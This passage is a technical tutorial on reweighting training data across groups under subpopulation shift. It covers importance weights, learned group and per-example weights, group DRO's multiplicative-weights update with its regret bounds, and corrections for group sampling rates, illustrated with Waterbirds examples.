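Weights can only change how much the existing examples count. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) compares weighting with changing the group proportions in the data itself. Its theoretical result concerns the estimated loss of a fixed model. If the target mixture and the total number of examples stay the same but the sampling shares vary, the variance above is smallest when $p_g$ is proportional to $t_g s_g$, so the best weights are proportional to $1/s_g$. For any other combination of weights and shares, some different set of shares gives the same expected value with a lower variance.

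If the losses vary equally within every group, the best weights are all equal, and the best dataset has the target proportions. With 4,795 Waterbirds images split equally among the four groups, the effective sample size would be 4,795 instead of 652. A large importance weight is therefore a sign that the dataset has too few examples of that group.

Rolf and colleagues tested how much importance weights help in practice on five datasets with two groups each: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions of older and younger patients, book reviews from two genres, records of online students with more or less education, and census records of men and women. They kept the training set size fixed, varied one group's share from 0 to 100%, and trained with and without the weights.

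Importance weights helped most when one group was almost absent from the training set, and they helped less as the groups' shares approached their best values. The weights made little difference to the random forests trained on the student and census data, and they increased the loss of the logistic regression trained on the book reviews. On the photographs, average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Between those shares, average loss was fairly flat while the losses of the individual groups changed a lot, so it was often possible to lower one group's loss without raising the average much.

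Rolf and colleagues also modelled how a group's loss falls as its training data grows. If the loss falls in proportion to $1/n_g^{a}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$, and the groups are otherwise alike, then sampling each group in proportion to $t_g^{1/(a+1)}$, where $t_g$ is its share of use, gives the lowest average loss in use. With $a = 1$, a group that makes up 1% of use should supply about 9% of the training data. With $a = 0.5$, close to what they measured on the photographs, it should supply about 4.5%.

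This is consistent with the earlier result, which favours the target proportions for measuring the loss of a fixed model. During training, a model learns more from the first few hundred examples of a group than from the next few hundred, so even someone who cares only about average loss has a reason to oversample small groups.

The fitted curves are less reliable as a guide to how much data to collect from each group. Rolf and colleagues fitted them to a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews per genre and used them to choose the shares for a larger dataset. On average, these shares gave a lower worst-group loss than equal shares or the population's shares. But in ten repetitions with a target of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

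### Why the textbook ratio need not be best

Weighting each group by $t_g/p_g$ makes the expected training loss equal to the target loss, but a model trains on one finite sample. Large weights make the model depend heavily on the few examples that happen to be in the rare group. Smaller weights correspond to a slightly wrong group mixture but use the data more efficiently.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, solved this trade-off for linear regression with two groups that share the same slopes but have different intercepts. Let $t$ be the target share of one group, $p$ its sampling share, and $v$ the share of the weighted loss that it gets in training. The textbook choice is $v = t$. The error from aiming at the wrong mixture is smallest at $v = t$, and the variance is smallest at $v = p$. The best value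 lies between them:

$$v^* = \frac{t + \kappa p}{1 + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,p(1-p)\,(a_1 - a_0)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $d$ the number of features, $n$ the number of training examples, and $a_1 - a_0$ the difference between the intercepts. A large $\kappa$ moves the best share closer to the group's share in the training data. $\kappa$ is large when data is scarce, the model has many features, or the groups barely differ.

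Suppose a group makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the target, with 50 features, unit noise and intercepts one unit apart. With 1,000 training examples, $\kappa$ is 0.57 and the best share is 23%, so the group's weight should be 2.3 instead of 3. The best share is 29% with 10,000 examples and 30% with unlimited data.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, found the same pattern for a wider class of convex losses. They bound the extra target loss by a bias term proportional to $(v - t)^2$ plus a variance term proportional to

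$$\frac{v^2}{n_1} + \frac{(1-v)^2}{n_0},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the group sizes. This second term is one divided by the effective sample size. The bound is smallest at a point between $t$ and $p$, and they suggest choosing that point by cross-validation, trying eleven evenly spaced values from one end to the other. If both groups have the same best model, the bias term vanishes and ordinary training is the best choice.

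On Waterbirds, moving the target shares halfway from equal shares to the training shares would lower the smallest group's weight from 21.4 to 11.2 and raise the effective sample size from 652 to 1,853. Whether that improves the model depends on how much the wrong mixture increases the target loss, so it is worth testing on held-out data.

Equal shares can also fail because groups differ in difficulty. Sagawa and colleagues sampled the six MultiNLI groups equally often and reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, against 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. They think training overemphasised the rare group and so did worse on the others. The gap from ERM is within sampling error, but equal sampling clearly did not help.

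### Learning one weight per group

Holstege and colleagues turned their analysis into a procedure that learns the group weights. An inner optimisation trains a model with the current weights, and an outer optimisation adjusts those weights to reduce the model's loss on held-out data. The textbook ratios still weight the held-out loss to correct for the difference between the training and target distributions, but they no longer determine how the model trains.

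Solving the outer problem requires knowing how the trained model would change if a group's weight changed slightly. The implicit function theorem gives this from the curvature of the training loss, without retraining the model. The calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which takes a lot of computation for a whole network. Holstege and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a network, froze it, and learned group weights only for retraining the last layer.

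For the worst-group objective there is no target mixture, so their procedure also keeps group weights $q$ for the held-out loss. It starts with all weights equal and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the last layer on the training data with training weights $v$.
2. Compute how a change in $v$ would affect the held-out loss, with each group's loss weighted by $q$.
3. Change $v$ in the direction that lowers this loss, and rescale it to sum to one.
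4. Multiply each $q_g$ by the exponential of a step size times group $g$'s loss, and rescale $q$ to sum to one.

At the end, it keeps the $v$ with the lowest worst-group loss. Ordinary group DRO overfits easily because it fits all the model's parameters to the worst group's training loss, whereas here the worst-group objective controls only a few importance weights.

Holstege and colleagues added learned weights to five existing methods and compared worst-group accuracy over five runs. The MultiNLI column uses a smaller two-class version of the dataset, so its figures cannot be compared with the MultiNLI results above.

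| Method | Waterbirds, standard → learned | CelebA, standard → learned | MultiNLI, standard → learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 82.6% → 85.4% | 85.7% → 87.0% | 72.1% → 76.1% |
| Discarding | 81.9% → 85.5% | 87.6% → 83.3% | 73.1% → 74.2% |
| DFR | 82.3% → 84.0% | 81.0% → 81.2% | 78.2% → 79.7% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% → 88.5% | 85.3% → 89.7% | 75.7% → 76.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.3% → 84.9% | 79.2% → 75.6% | 72.4% → 76.2% |

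Worst-group accuracy improved in 13 of the 15 cases, even though the learned weights for the first three methods were optimised for average accuracy over equally weighted groups. The comparison may slightly favour the standard weights, because Holstege and colleagues tuned the other settings for those weights and then reused them with the learned weights. With only five runs per case, some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

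The gains should be largest when data is scarce, and a test with loss weighting on CelebA partly supports this. Holstege and colleagues found that the benefit of learned weights peaked when they kept about 10% of the data and was smaller at 5%. They suspect that at 5% the held-out set was too small to guide the choice of weights.

### Learning one weight per example

A group weight gives mislabelled examples the same weight as the rest of their group. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GSR, which learns a weight for each example and needs no group labels on the training data. It does need a smaller set of group-labelled examples. They took these from the benchmarks' validation data, then used half to guide the weights and half to select the final model.

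The method first trains the network by ERM on about 90% of the training data and then freezes everything except the last layer. The remaining 10% starts with equal weights. At each step, GSR fits the last layer to this weighted data and estimates how a little more weight on example $i$ would change the loss of each group in the guiding set. This estimate is the influence function:

$$I_{i,g} = -\nabla L_g^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i.$$

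Here $\nabla L_g$ is the gradient of group $g$'s loss on the guiding set, $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative influence means more weight on the example would reduce the group's loss. GSR averages the influences over groups, giving most weight to groups that have had high losses. It then raises the weights of helpful examples, lowers those of harmful ones, and sets any negative example weight to zero.

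Retraining only the last layer keeps $H$ small and, with a penalty on large parameters, makes the training problem convex, as the formula requires. Using data that the network has not yet seen also matters, because reweighting examples that a network already fits perfectly has little effect.

The table compares the worst-group accuracy of GSR, GSR without $H$, and two methods that use fixed, balanced groups. Equal-share resampling requires group labels for all the training data. DFR uses the same group-labelled data as GSR but trains on it directly.

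| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-share resampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| GSR without $H$ | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| GSR | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |

GSR's average over the four datasets is one point above DFR's. Nearly all of that difference comes from MultiNLI, and GSR does worse than DFR on CelebA. The curvature matrix appears to matter, since removing it lowered accuracy on every dataset, by up to 5 points on Waterbirds.

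GSR generally raised the total weight of the rare groups. In its best models, however, the groups did not have equal totals, as they would under the equal-shares convention, and weights varied widely within each group.

Qiao and colleagues also flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the reweighted data, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, GSR gave weights close to zero to almost all of the mislabelled examples from the rare groups, whereas a fixed weight of 21.4 would have amplified those errors.

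This protection depends on clean labels in the guiding set. Using the same examples to guide the weights and to select the model led to overfitting on CelebA, so the method splits its labelled data. Like most methods that favour the worst group, GSR also lowers average accuracy.

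## Updating the group weights multiplicatively

Group DRO starts with equal group weights and repeatedly multiplies each one by a factor that grows with its group's loss. Holstege et al. and Konti et al. use the same rule in their methods. It comes from the theory of repeated decisions, where it performs almost as well as the best of several options without knowing in advance which one is best.

### Prediction with expert advice

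In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) explain the idea using the example of an investor who predicts each morning whether a stock will rise or fall. The investor sees the predictions of $n$ experts, who may be skilled, unskilled or copying one another. Following the majority fails if most experts are usually wrong.

The weighted majority algorithm of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth starts by giving every expert a weight of one. Each day the investor follows the side with more total weight, then multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by $1-\eta$, where the step size $\eta$ is at most one half. If some expert makes $k$ mistakes in all, the investor makes at most

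$$2(1+\eta)\,k + \frac{2\ln n}{\eta}.$$

With 16 experts, $\eta = 0.1$ and a best expert who is wrong 100 times, the investor makes at most 275 mistakes. If the investor instead picks a side at random, with probability proportional to the total weight of the experts on that side, the factor of two disappears from the bound and the expected number of mistakes is at most 138.

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire generalised the method in 1997 to costs of any size. Their Hedge algorithm multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta \times \text{cost})$. Game theory has had a related method, "fictitious play", since the early 1950s, in which each player chooses the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Multiplicative weights are a softer version that favours the better replies without dropping the others. Arora and colleagues found the same rule in work on optimisation and machine learning,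 including AdaBoost, which applies it to the weights of individual training examples.

In group reweighting, the groups take the place of the experts. The sign changes, because the investor wants low costs while the group weights should move toward high losses. With $m$ groups, the update is

$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j \exp(\eta L_j)},$$

where $\eta$ is now the weight step size.

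The limits on the investor's mistakes hold for any sequence of events, even one that an opponent picks after seeing the current weights. This matters here because group losses depend on the weights. When a group's weight rises, training emphasises that group more and its loss usually falls.

### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues alternate this update with ordinary gradient steps. Each training step works as follows:

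1. Draw a group $g$, with all $m$ groups equally likely.
2. Draw an example $(x, y)$ from that group and compute its loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell(\theta; x, y))$.
4. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
5. Move the model by $-\alpha\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $q_g$ is the new weight.

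In practice, group DRO uses batches of examples and adds momentum to the model's updates. Computing the losses and gradients takes most of the time, so group DRO runs less than 5% slower than ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

As an example, suppose four groups start with equal weights and we know all four losses. The table uses a weight step size of 0.5 except in the last column.

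| Group | Loss | Factor | Weight after one step | Weight after ten steps | Weight after ten steps, step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.051 | 0.197 | 0.004 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.350 | 0.253 | 0.047 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.822 | 0.342 | 0.943 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.105 | 0.207 | 0.006 | 0.242 |

The ten-step columns assume constant losses, but losses would change in real training. After ten steps, group 3 has 94% of the weight at a step size of 0.5 but only 27% at 0.01.

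Each update multiplies the ratio between two groups' weights by $\exp(\eta \times \text{the difference in their losses})$. Group 3's loss is 0.6 above group 2's, so the ratio of group 3's weight to group 2's doubles about every 2.3 steps at a step size of 0.5, and about every 116 steps at 0.01. Adding the same constant to every loss does not change these ratios.

The algorithm updates only the group it has drawn, and since losses are never negative, that group's weight never falls. Drawing group 1 would raise its weight from 0.25 to 0.26, although it has the lowest loss. Drawing group 3 would raise its weight to 0.38. If the algorithm draws each group once while the losses stay the same, the weights match the one-step column. Repeatedly drawing an easy group can still raise its weight for a while.

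Sampling also explains why the algorithm uses a weighted sum instead of the largest group loss. The largest of several noisy losses tends to be too high, but a weighted sum is unbiased if its weights do not depend on the same examples. An earlier algorithm that trained on the group with the worst average loss at each step was unstable in some of Sagawa and colleagues' trials.

Step 5 has a little of the same bias, because the drawn group's new weight already reflects the example's loss. With a loss of 1.2, this makes the model's update less than 1% larger at a group-weight step size of 0.01, and about 50% larger at 0.5.

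### Deriving the rule from an entropy penalty

The exponential factor follows from a simple requirement: give more weight to groups with high losses, but do not move far from the current weights. The new weights solve

$$\max_{q}\;\left\{\sum_g q_g L_g \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_g q_g \ln\frac{q_g}{q_g^{\text{old}}}\right\},$$

where the second sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the new and old weights. It is zero when they are the same and grows as they move apart. Without this penalty, the solution would put all the weight on the worst group at once.

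At the maximum, no transfer of weight between groups can help, so the derivative with respect to $q_g$ must equal the same constant $\lambda$ for every group:

$$L_g - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{q_g}{q_g^{\text{old}}} + 1\right) = \lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_g = c\; q_g^{\text{old}} \exp(\eta L_g).$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every group, and its value makes the weights sum to one. This gives the multiplicative-weights update.

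In optimisation theory, this update is called mirror ascent, which is gradient ascent with relative entropy in place of squared distance. The gradient of the weighted loss with respect to $q_g$ is $L_g$, so ordinary gradient ascent would add $\eta L_g$ to each weight and then move to the nearest set of valid weights. In the example above with a step size of 0.5, that would give groups 1 and 4 a weight of zero after two steps, and group 3 all the weight after four. Multiplicative weights get small but stay positive, so every group keeps some influence on the model. However, a group whose weight has become tiny can take a long time to recover. If groups 1 and 3 swapped losses after the ten steps in the table, their weights would need another ten steps to become equal.

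The same derivation works when the weights must satisfy further limits. Arora and colleagues apply the usual update and then choose the allowed weights with the lowest relative entropy to the result. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) uses such limits to stop a few outlier groups from dominating training. If no group may have more than half of the weight, the largest possible weighted loss for the four groups above is the average of the two highest losses, 0.9, instead of the highest loss, 1.2.

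### Softmax weights and the log-sum-exp loss

If the weights start equal, repeated updates give each group a weight proportional to the exponential of its accumulated loss:

$$q_g \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_t L_g(\theta_t)\Big).$$

This is a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. A related rule uses only the current losses, setting $q_g \propto \exp(\eta L_g(\theta))$. These weights are the exact solution when the penalty measures distance from equal weights instead of from the previous weights.

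Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, include a proof of the standard result that this rule turns the worst-group objective into a smooth loss, the log-sum-exp:

$$\max_q\left\{\sum_g q_g L_g + \frac{1}{\eta}H(q)\right\} = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_g \exp(\eta L_g).$$

Here $H(q) = -\sum_g q_g \ln q_g$ is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are equal. To check the formula, let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentials. The softmax weights satisfy $\ln q_g = \eta L_g - \ln Z$, so $H(q)/\eta$ equals $(\ln Z)/\eta$ minus the weighted loss. Adding the weighted loss gives $(\ln Z)/\eta$.

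The sum $Z$ is at least $\exp(\eta \max_g L_g)$ and at most $m$ times that, and therefore

$$\max_g L_g \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_g \exp(\eta L_g) \;\le\; \max_g L_g + \frac{\ln m}{\eta}.$$

A model that minimises the log-sum-exp loss thus has a worst-group loss at most $(\ln m)/\eta$ above the lowest achievable one. For the four groups in the example and $\eta = 0.5$, the log-sum-exp is 3.35 and the worst-group loss is 1.2. The gap between them is 2.15 and the limit on it is 2.77, which is too loose to be useful for losses of this size. With $\eta = 5$, the log-sum-exp is 1.21 and the limit on the gap is 0.28. As $\eta$ approaches zero, minimising the log-sum-exp becomes the same as minimising the plain average of the group losses.

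The gradient of the log-sum-exp loss is the sum of the group gradients weighted by the softmax weights. One gradient step on it is therefore the same as computing the softmax weights, holding them fixed and taking one gradient step on the weighted loss.

Accumulated losses lead to more extreme weights than current losses do. If the losses do not change, ten updates at a step size of 0.5 give the same weights as one softmax with $\eta = 5$, and 100 updates match $\eta = 50$. So the pull toward equal weights fades during training in group DRO, but not when the weights are a softmax of current losses. Panaganti and colleagues compromise by applying the exponential to a moving average of recent losses.

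Software can use the same name for both rules. GOOD, a code library for testing methods on graph data that differs from the training data, resets the group weights to one each time it computes its group DRO loss, so the weights never accumulate. Its documentation gives an example step size of 0.1. At that value, the four losses in the table would give group 3 about 27% of the weight at every step. If the weights accumulated, group 3 would have 94% after 50 steps. A step size that works well in one implementation may therefore have almost no effect in another.

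### How far the weights can fall behind the worst group

The theory measures the quality of the weights by their regret. This is the total loss of the group that turned out worst over the whole run, minus the total weighted loss under the weights actually used:

$$R_q = \max_g \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_g(\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_g q_g^{(t)} L_g(\theta_t).$$

Low regret means the weights did nearly as well at finding high losses as a fixed choice made with hindsight.

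The proof tracks the sum of the weights before rescaling. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and $M$. Each group starts with a weight of one, and step $t$ multiplies that weight by $\exp(\eta L_g(\theta_t))$. Let $W$ be the sum of the weights after $T$ steps.

- **$W$ is large if any group has a high total loss.** The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so $\ln W \ge \eta \sum_t L_g(\theta_t)$ for every group $g$.
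- **$W$ can grow only as fast as the weighted loss allows.** Step $t$ multiplies the total by $\sum_g q_g^{(t)} \exp(\eta L_g(\theta_t))$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard limit on the average of an exponential, puts this factor at or below $\exp\big(\eta \sum_g q_g^{(t)} L_g(\theta_t) + \eta^2M^2/8\big)$. The total starts at $m$, so $\ln W \le \ln m + \eta \sum_t\sum_g q_g^{(t)} L_g(\theta_t) + \eta^2M^2T/8$.

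Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$R_q \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta M^2 T}{8}.$$

In the ten-step example, group 3 has a total loss of 12 and the total weighted loss is 9.02, so the regret is 2.98. The formula gives an upper bound of 3.67.

The term $(\ln m)/\eta$ is the cost of starting without knowing which group is worst, and a larger step size reduces it. The other term is the cost of overreacting, and a larger step size increases it. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln m / T}\,/M$, which limits the average regret per step to $M\sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$. For four groups and losses between 0 and 1, the limits on average regret are:

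| Training steps | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.5 | Best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.463 | 0.072 | 0.048 (at 0.19) |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.008 (at 0.033) |

These are worst-case limits, and actual regret is often lower, but they show that a step size suited to a long run can be far too small for a short one. When Sagawa and colleagues used early stopping on Waterbirds, they trained for one epoch in batches of 128, which is only 38 steps. With a step size of 0.01, a group whose loss stayed one unit above that of the other three groups would go from 25% to 33% of the weight over those steps, so the run would be close to training with fixed equal shares.

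The starting weights matter too. Arora and colleagues give a second proof that tracks the relative entropy between the current weights and the best fixed mixture, and the starting value of this entropy replaces $\ln m$. On Waterbirds, it is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ with equal starting weights. If the weights started at the groups' shares of the training data, it could be as high as 4.45, because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images. The weights would then take about three times as long to shift to that group.

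### From low regret to a near-optimal model

Soma and colleagues treat training as a game in which one player sets the parameters $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss, $f(\theta, q) = \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, and the other sets the group weights $q$ to raise it. The model has a regret as well, which compares it with the best fixed model for the same sequence of weights:

$$R_\theta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t, q^{(t)}) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta, q^{(t)}).$$

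Gradient descent keeps this low when the losses are convex. A step from a model that does worse than the best fixed one also moves the parameters toward the best one, apart from a small error that depends on the learning rate. Adding up the steps gives

$$R_\theta \le \frac{D^2}{2\alpha} + \frac{\alpha G^2 T}{2},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed parameter settings and $G$ is the largest gradient length.

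Now let $\bar\theta$ be the average of all the parameter settings visited during training. Its worst-group loss satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_g L_g(\bar\theta) &\le \max_g \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_g(\theta_t) && \text{(convex losses)}\\
&\le \frac{1}{T}\sum_t f(\theta_t, q^{(t)}) + \frac{R_q}{T} && \text{(regret of the weights)}\\
&\le \min_\theta \frac{1}{T}\sum_t f(\theta, q^{(t)}) + \frac{R_\theta + R_q}{T} && \text{(regret of the model)}\\
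&\le \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) + \frac{R_\theta + R_q}{T}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line holds because a weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest one. So the averaged model's worst-group loss exceeds the best possible value by at most the sum of the two regrets divided by $T$. With the best step sizes, this is at most $\big(DG + M\sqrt{(\ln m)/2}\,\big)/\sqrt{T}$.

The guarantee covers the averaged model, but not necessarily the latest one. Suppose two groups have losses $(1+\theta)/2$ and $(1-\theta)/2$, and training alternates between $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$. Every model has a worst-group loss of 1, while their average, $\theta = 0$, has the best possible worst-group loss, 0.5. The weights and the model can cycle similarly in real runs.

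The argument so far assumes exact group losses and gradients. With sampled ones, the proof needs extra terms for the noise. Sagawa and colleagues used a theorem by Arkadi Nemirovski and colleagues to show that the expected excess of their algorithm's averaged model is at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \ln m)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are limits on the size of the parameters, gradients and losses. The excess shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the factor $m$ in front comes from drawing one group at a time.

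With four groups and all three limits equal to one, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps if each step uses a single example, or about 800 if each step uses exact losses and gradients for every group. Real convex problems may need far fewer steps, since both formulas cover the worst case.

Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed excess takes four times as many steps. Soma and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate if it learns about the groups only through single random examples. With a finite training set, an algorithm can get around this limit by going back over the same data. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) discusses methods that use repeated passes to reduce the noise. Apart from the time spent on those passes, their running time grows in proportion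 to one divided by the target excess, rather than one divided by its square.

### The assumptions that neural networks break

The proof uses convexity twice, but neural networks do not have convex losses. It first uses convexity to bound the model's regret, and this step can fail because gradient descent on a non-convex loss can settle in a poor local minimum and never approach the best fixed model. It also uses convexity when it averages the models. If a loss has minima at $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$, both models can be perfect while their average, $\theta = 0$, is poor.

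The proof also assumes limits on the parameters, gradients and losses that training rarely enforces. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit. A model that gives the correct class a probability of one in 10,000 has a loss of 9.2 on that example. Since the best step size is proportional to $1/M$, a few extreme losses can make a reasonable step size too large.

The training procedure also differs from the one in the proof. Sagawa and colleagues used momentum for the image models and AdamW for the language model instead of plain gradient descent. They also kept the model from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data instead of averaging all the models. Panaganti and colleagues prove a similar theorem for convex losses and warn that it is not a literal convergence guarantee for neural networks.

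The limit on the weights' regret still holds, because its proof makes no assumption about how the model changes. The proof requires only bounded losses and an update that uses every group's loss at every step. If the weighted training loss averages 0.20 over a run and the average regret is at most 0.01, then no group's training loss averages more than 0.21. A model picked at random from the steps of that run therefore has an expected training loss of at most 0.21 on every group, even if the network is far from convex.

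This limit does not prevent any particular model, including the last one, from doing badly on some group. It also applies only to training loss. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss on any group, so the group weights barely change, and the limit holds however badly the network does on test data from the rare groups.

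## Correcting group losses for how often each group is sampled

The regret bounds for group DRO assume that every update uses the exact loss of every group. In practice, each update estimates these losses from a batch, which may contain few or no examples of a rare group. If the estimates ignore how often each group is sampled, the update moves weight toward the groups with the most data instead of those with the highest loss. Importance weights correct this too, when applied to the losses used to update the group weights.

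### How sampling rates bias the weights

Multiplying $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta L_g)$ adds $\eta L_g$ to the logarithm of the weight. Suppose that a procedure draws one example at a time at the groups' natural rates and updates only the drawn group. Group $g$ comes up in a fraction $p_g$ of the steps, so before rescaling its log-weight grows on average by

$$\eta\, p_g L_g \quad \text{per step.}$$

Suppose one group in a dataset has a share of 0.90 and a loss of 0.3, and another has a share of 0.01 and a loss of 2. Their log-weights grow by $0.27\eta$ and $0.02\eta$ per step, so the easy group gains weight much faster than the hard one. With equal starting weights, constant losses and a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, the easy group would typically have about 12 times the hard group's weight after 100 steps.

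The model's update has the same bias. Group DRO multiplies the drawn example's gradient by $q_g$, so at natural sampling rates the average step follows $\sum_g p_g q_g \nabla L_g$. Together, the two updates solve a different problem from the intended one:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, p_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_g\, p_g L_g(\theta).$$

The product $p_g L_g$ is group $g$'s contribution to the average loss, and this contribution is small for any rare group. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land would need 62 times the loss of landbirds on land before the update favoured the waterbirds.

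Dividing each drawn loss by $p_g$ removes the bias, because the average growth becomes $\eta\, p_g \times L_g/p_g = \eta L_g$. In the example, the hard group would then have 12 times the easy group's weight after about 15 steps.

The correction increases variance. If all examples in a group have the same loss, the corrected loss from one draw has variance $L_g^2(1-p_g)/p_g$. For the hard group this is 396 around a mean of 2, a standard deviation of about 20. Sampling four groups with equal probability would reduce the variance for the same loss to 12. At natural rates, one draw of the hard group adds $200\eta$ to its log-weight, which multiplies the weight by 7.4 at a step size of 0.01, and the group then does not appear again for about 100 steps.

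### Balanced batches, group means and division by the share

Batches soften the problem without removing it. A batch of 128 images drawn uniformly from Waterbirds contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and the chance that it contains none is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{56}{4795}\right)^{128} \approx 22\%.$$

One remedy is to balance the batches by sampling every group with equal probability. A batch of 128 will contain about 32 images from each of four groups, and a group is practically never missing. Each group's mean loss then needs no further correction. The drawback, as with any resampling, is that a large network can memorise the few rare images.

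A second remedy keeps the natural batches but averages the losses within each group before the update. A group's size then matters only through the batches that miss it, and with batches of $B$ examples its log-weight grows on average by

$$\eta\left[1-(1-p_g)^B\right] L_g.$$

With $B=1$ this is the biased rule again. With $B=128$, the factor in brackets is 0.78 for waterbirds on land and at least 0.99 for the other three groups, so the remaining bias is mild. With $B=32$, it falls to 0.31 for waterbirds on land and 0.71 for landbirds on water. Group means therefore correct the bias reasonably well only when most batches contain every group. They also make the model's steps noisy, because about a third of the batches of 128 contain exactly one waterbird on land, and that image gets the group's whole weight, which is half of the total if $q_g$ is 0.5.

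The third remedy divides the sum of a group's losses in the batch by $B p_g$, the expected number of its examples in a batch, rather than the actual number. This estimate equals $L_g$ on average, but it is noisy even when every image in the group has the same loss. If that loss is 2, the estimate for waterbirds on land is 0 when the batch has no such image, 1.3 when it has one and 2.7 when it has two.

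The table gives the average growth in log-weight per unit of loss, with $\eta$ left out, for the largest and smallest Waterbirds groups at a batch size of 128. If a method is correct, the numbers in its row are equal.

| Batches and score | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Natural batches, group's losses summed and divided by 128 | 0.73 | 0.012 |
| Natural batches, group means | 1.00 | 0.78 |
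| Natural batches, sum divided by expected count | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced batches, group means | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Natural batches, group means divided by share | 1.37 | 67 |
| Balanced batches, group means divided by share of the dataset | 1.37 | 86 |

The last two rows show the error of correcting twice. A group mean already removes the effect of the group's size, so also dividing it by the group's share shifts weight toward rare groups no matter how well the model does on them. In the last row, waterbirds on land with a loss of 0.05 would gain weight faster than landbirds on land with a loss of 2. The correction should use each group's share under the sampler. In balanced batches that share is $1/m$ for all $m$ groups, so dividing by it only rescales the step size.

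The same mistake can occur in the model's update. Some algorithms draw groups with probability $q_g$, so the average gradient is already $\sum_g q_g \nabla L_g$. Multiplying the drawn gradient by $q_g$ as well squares the weights. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first group would then get 94% of the total weight instead of 70%.

You can quickly catch most of these errors by giving the weight update the same constant loss for every example and running it for many steps with a small step size. If one group's weight drifts steadily upward, that group's score still depends on how often it appears.

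### What public implementations do

The code published by Sagawa and colleagues includes a sample group DRO command for each of CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. All three commands use both `--robust` and `--reweight_groups`, which fits the paper's algorithm, where every group is equally likely to be drawn. With `--robust` alone, the weight update may run on batches that follow the dataset's own group proportions.

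Another public implementation, *algorithms/groupDRO.py source*, begins with an assertion that stops the program unless the settings call for uniform sampling over groups. The code then puts each group's loss into the exponential update without dividing by the group's share. This is correct only under uniform sampling, so deleting the assertion to keep natural batches changes the objective.

The graph-data library GOOD resets its group weights at every batch. It averages the losses within each group and skips any group with no examples in the batch. With uniformly drawn Waterbirds batches of 128, it would skip waterbirds on land at 22% of the steps.

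### How many examples the theory asks for

Optimisation theorists measure sample complexity as the number of examples an algorithm needs to bring the worst-group loss of its averaged model within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. Their results cover convex losses and assume the algorithm can draw fresh examples from any group at will.

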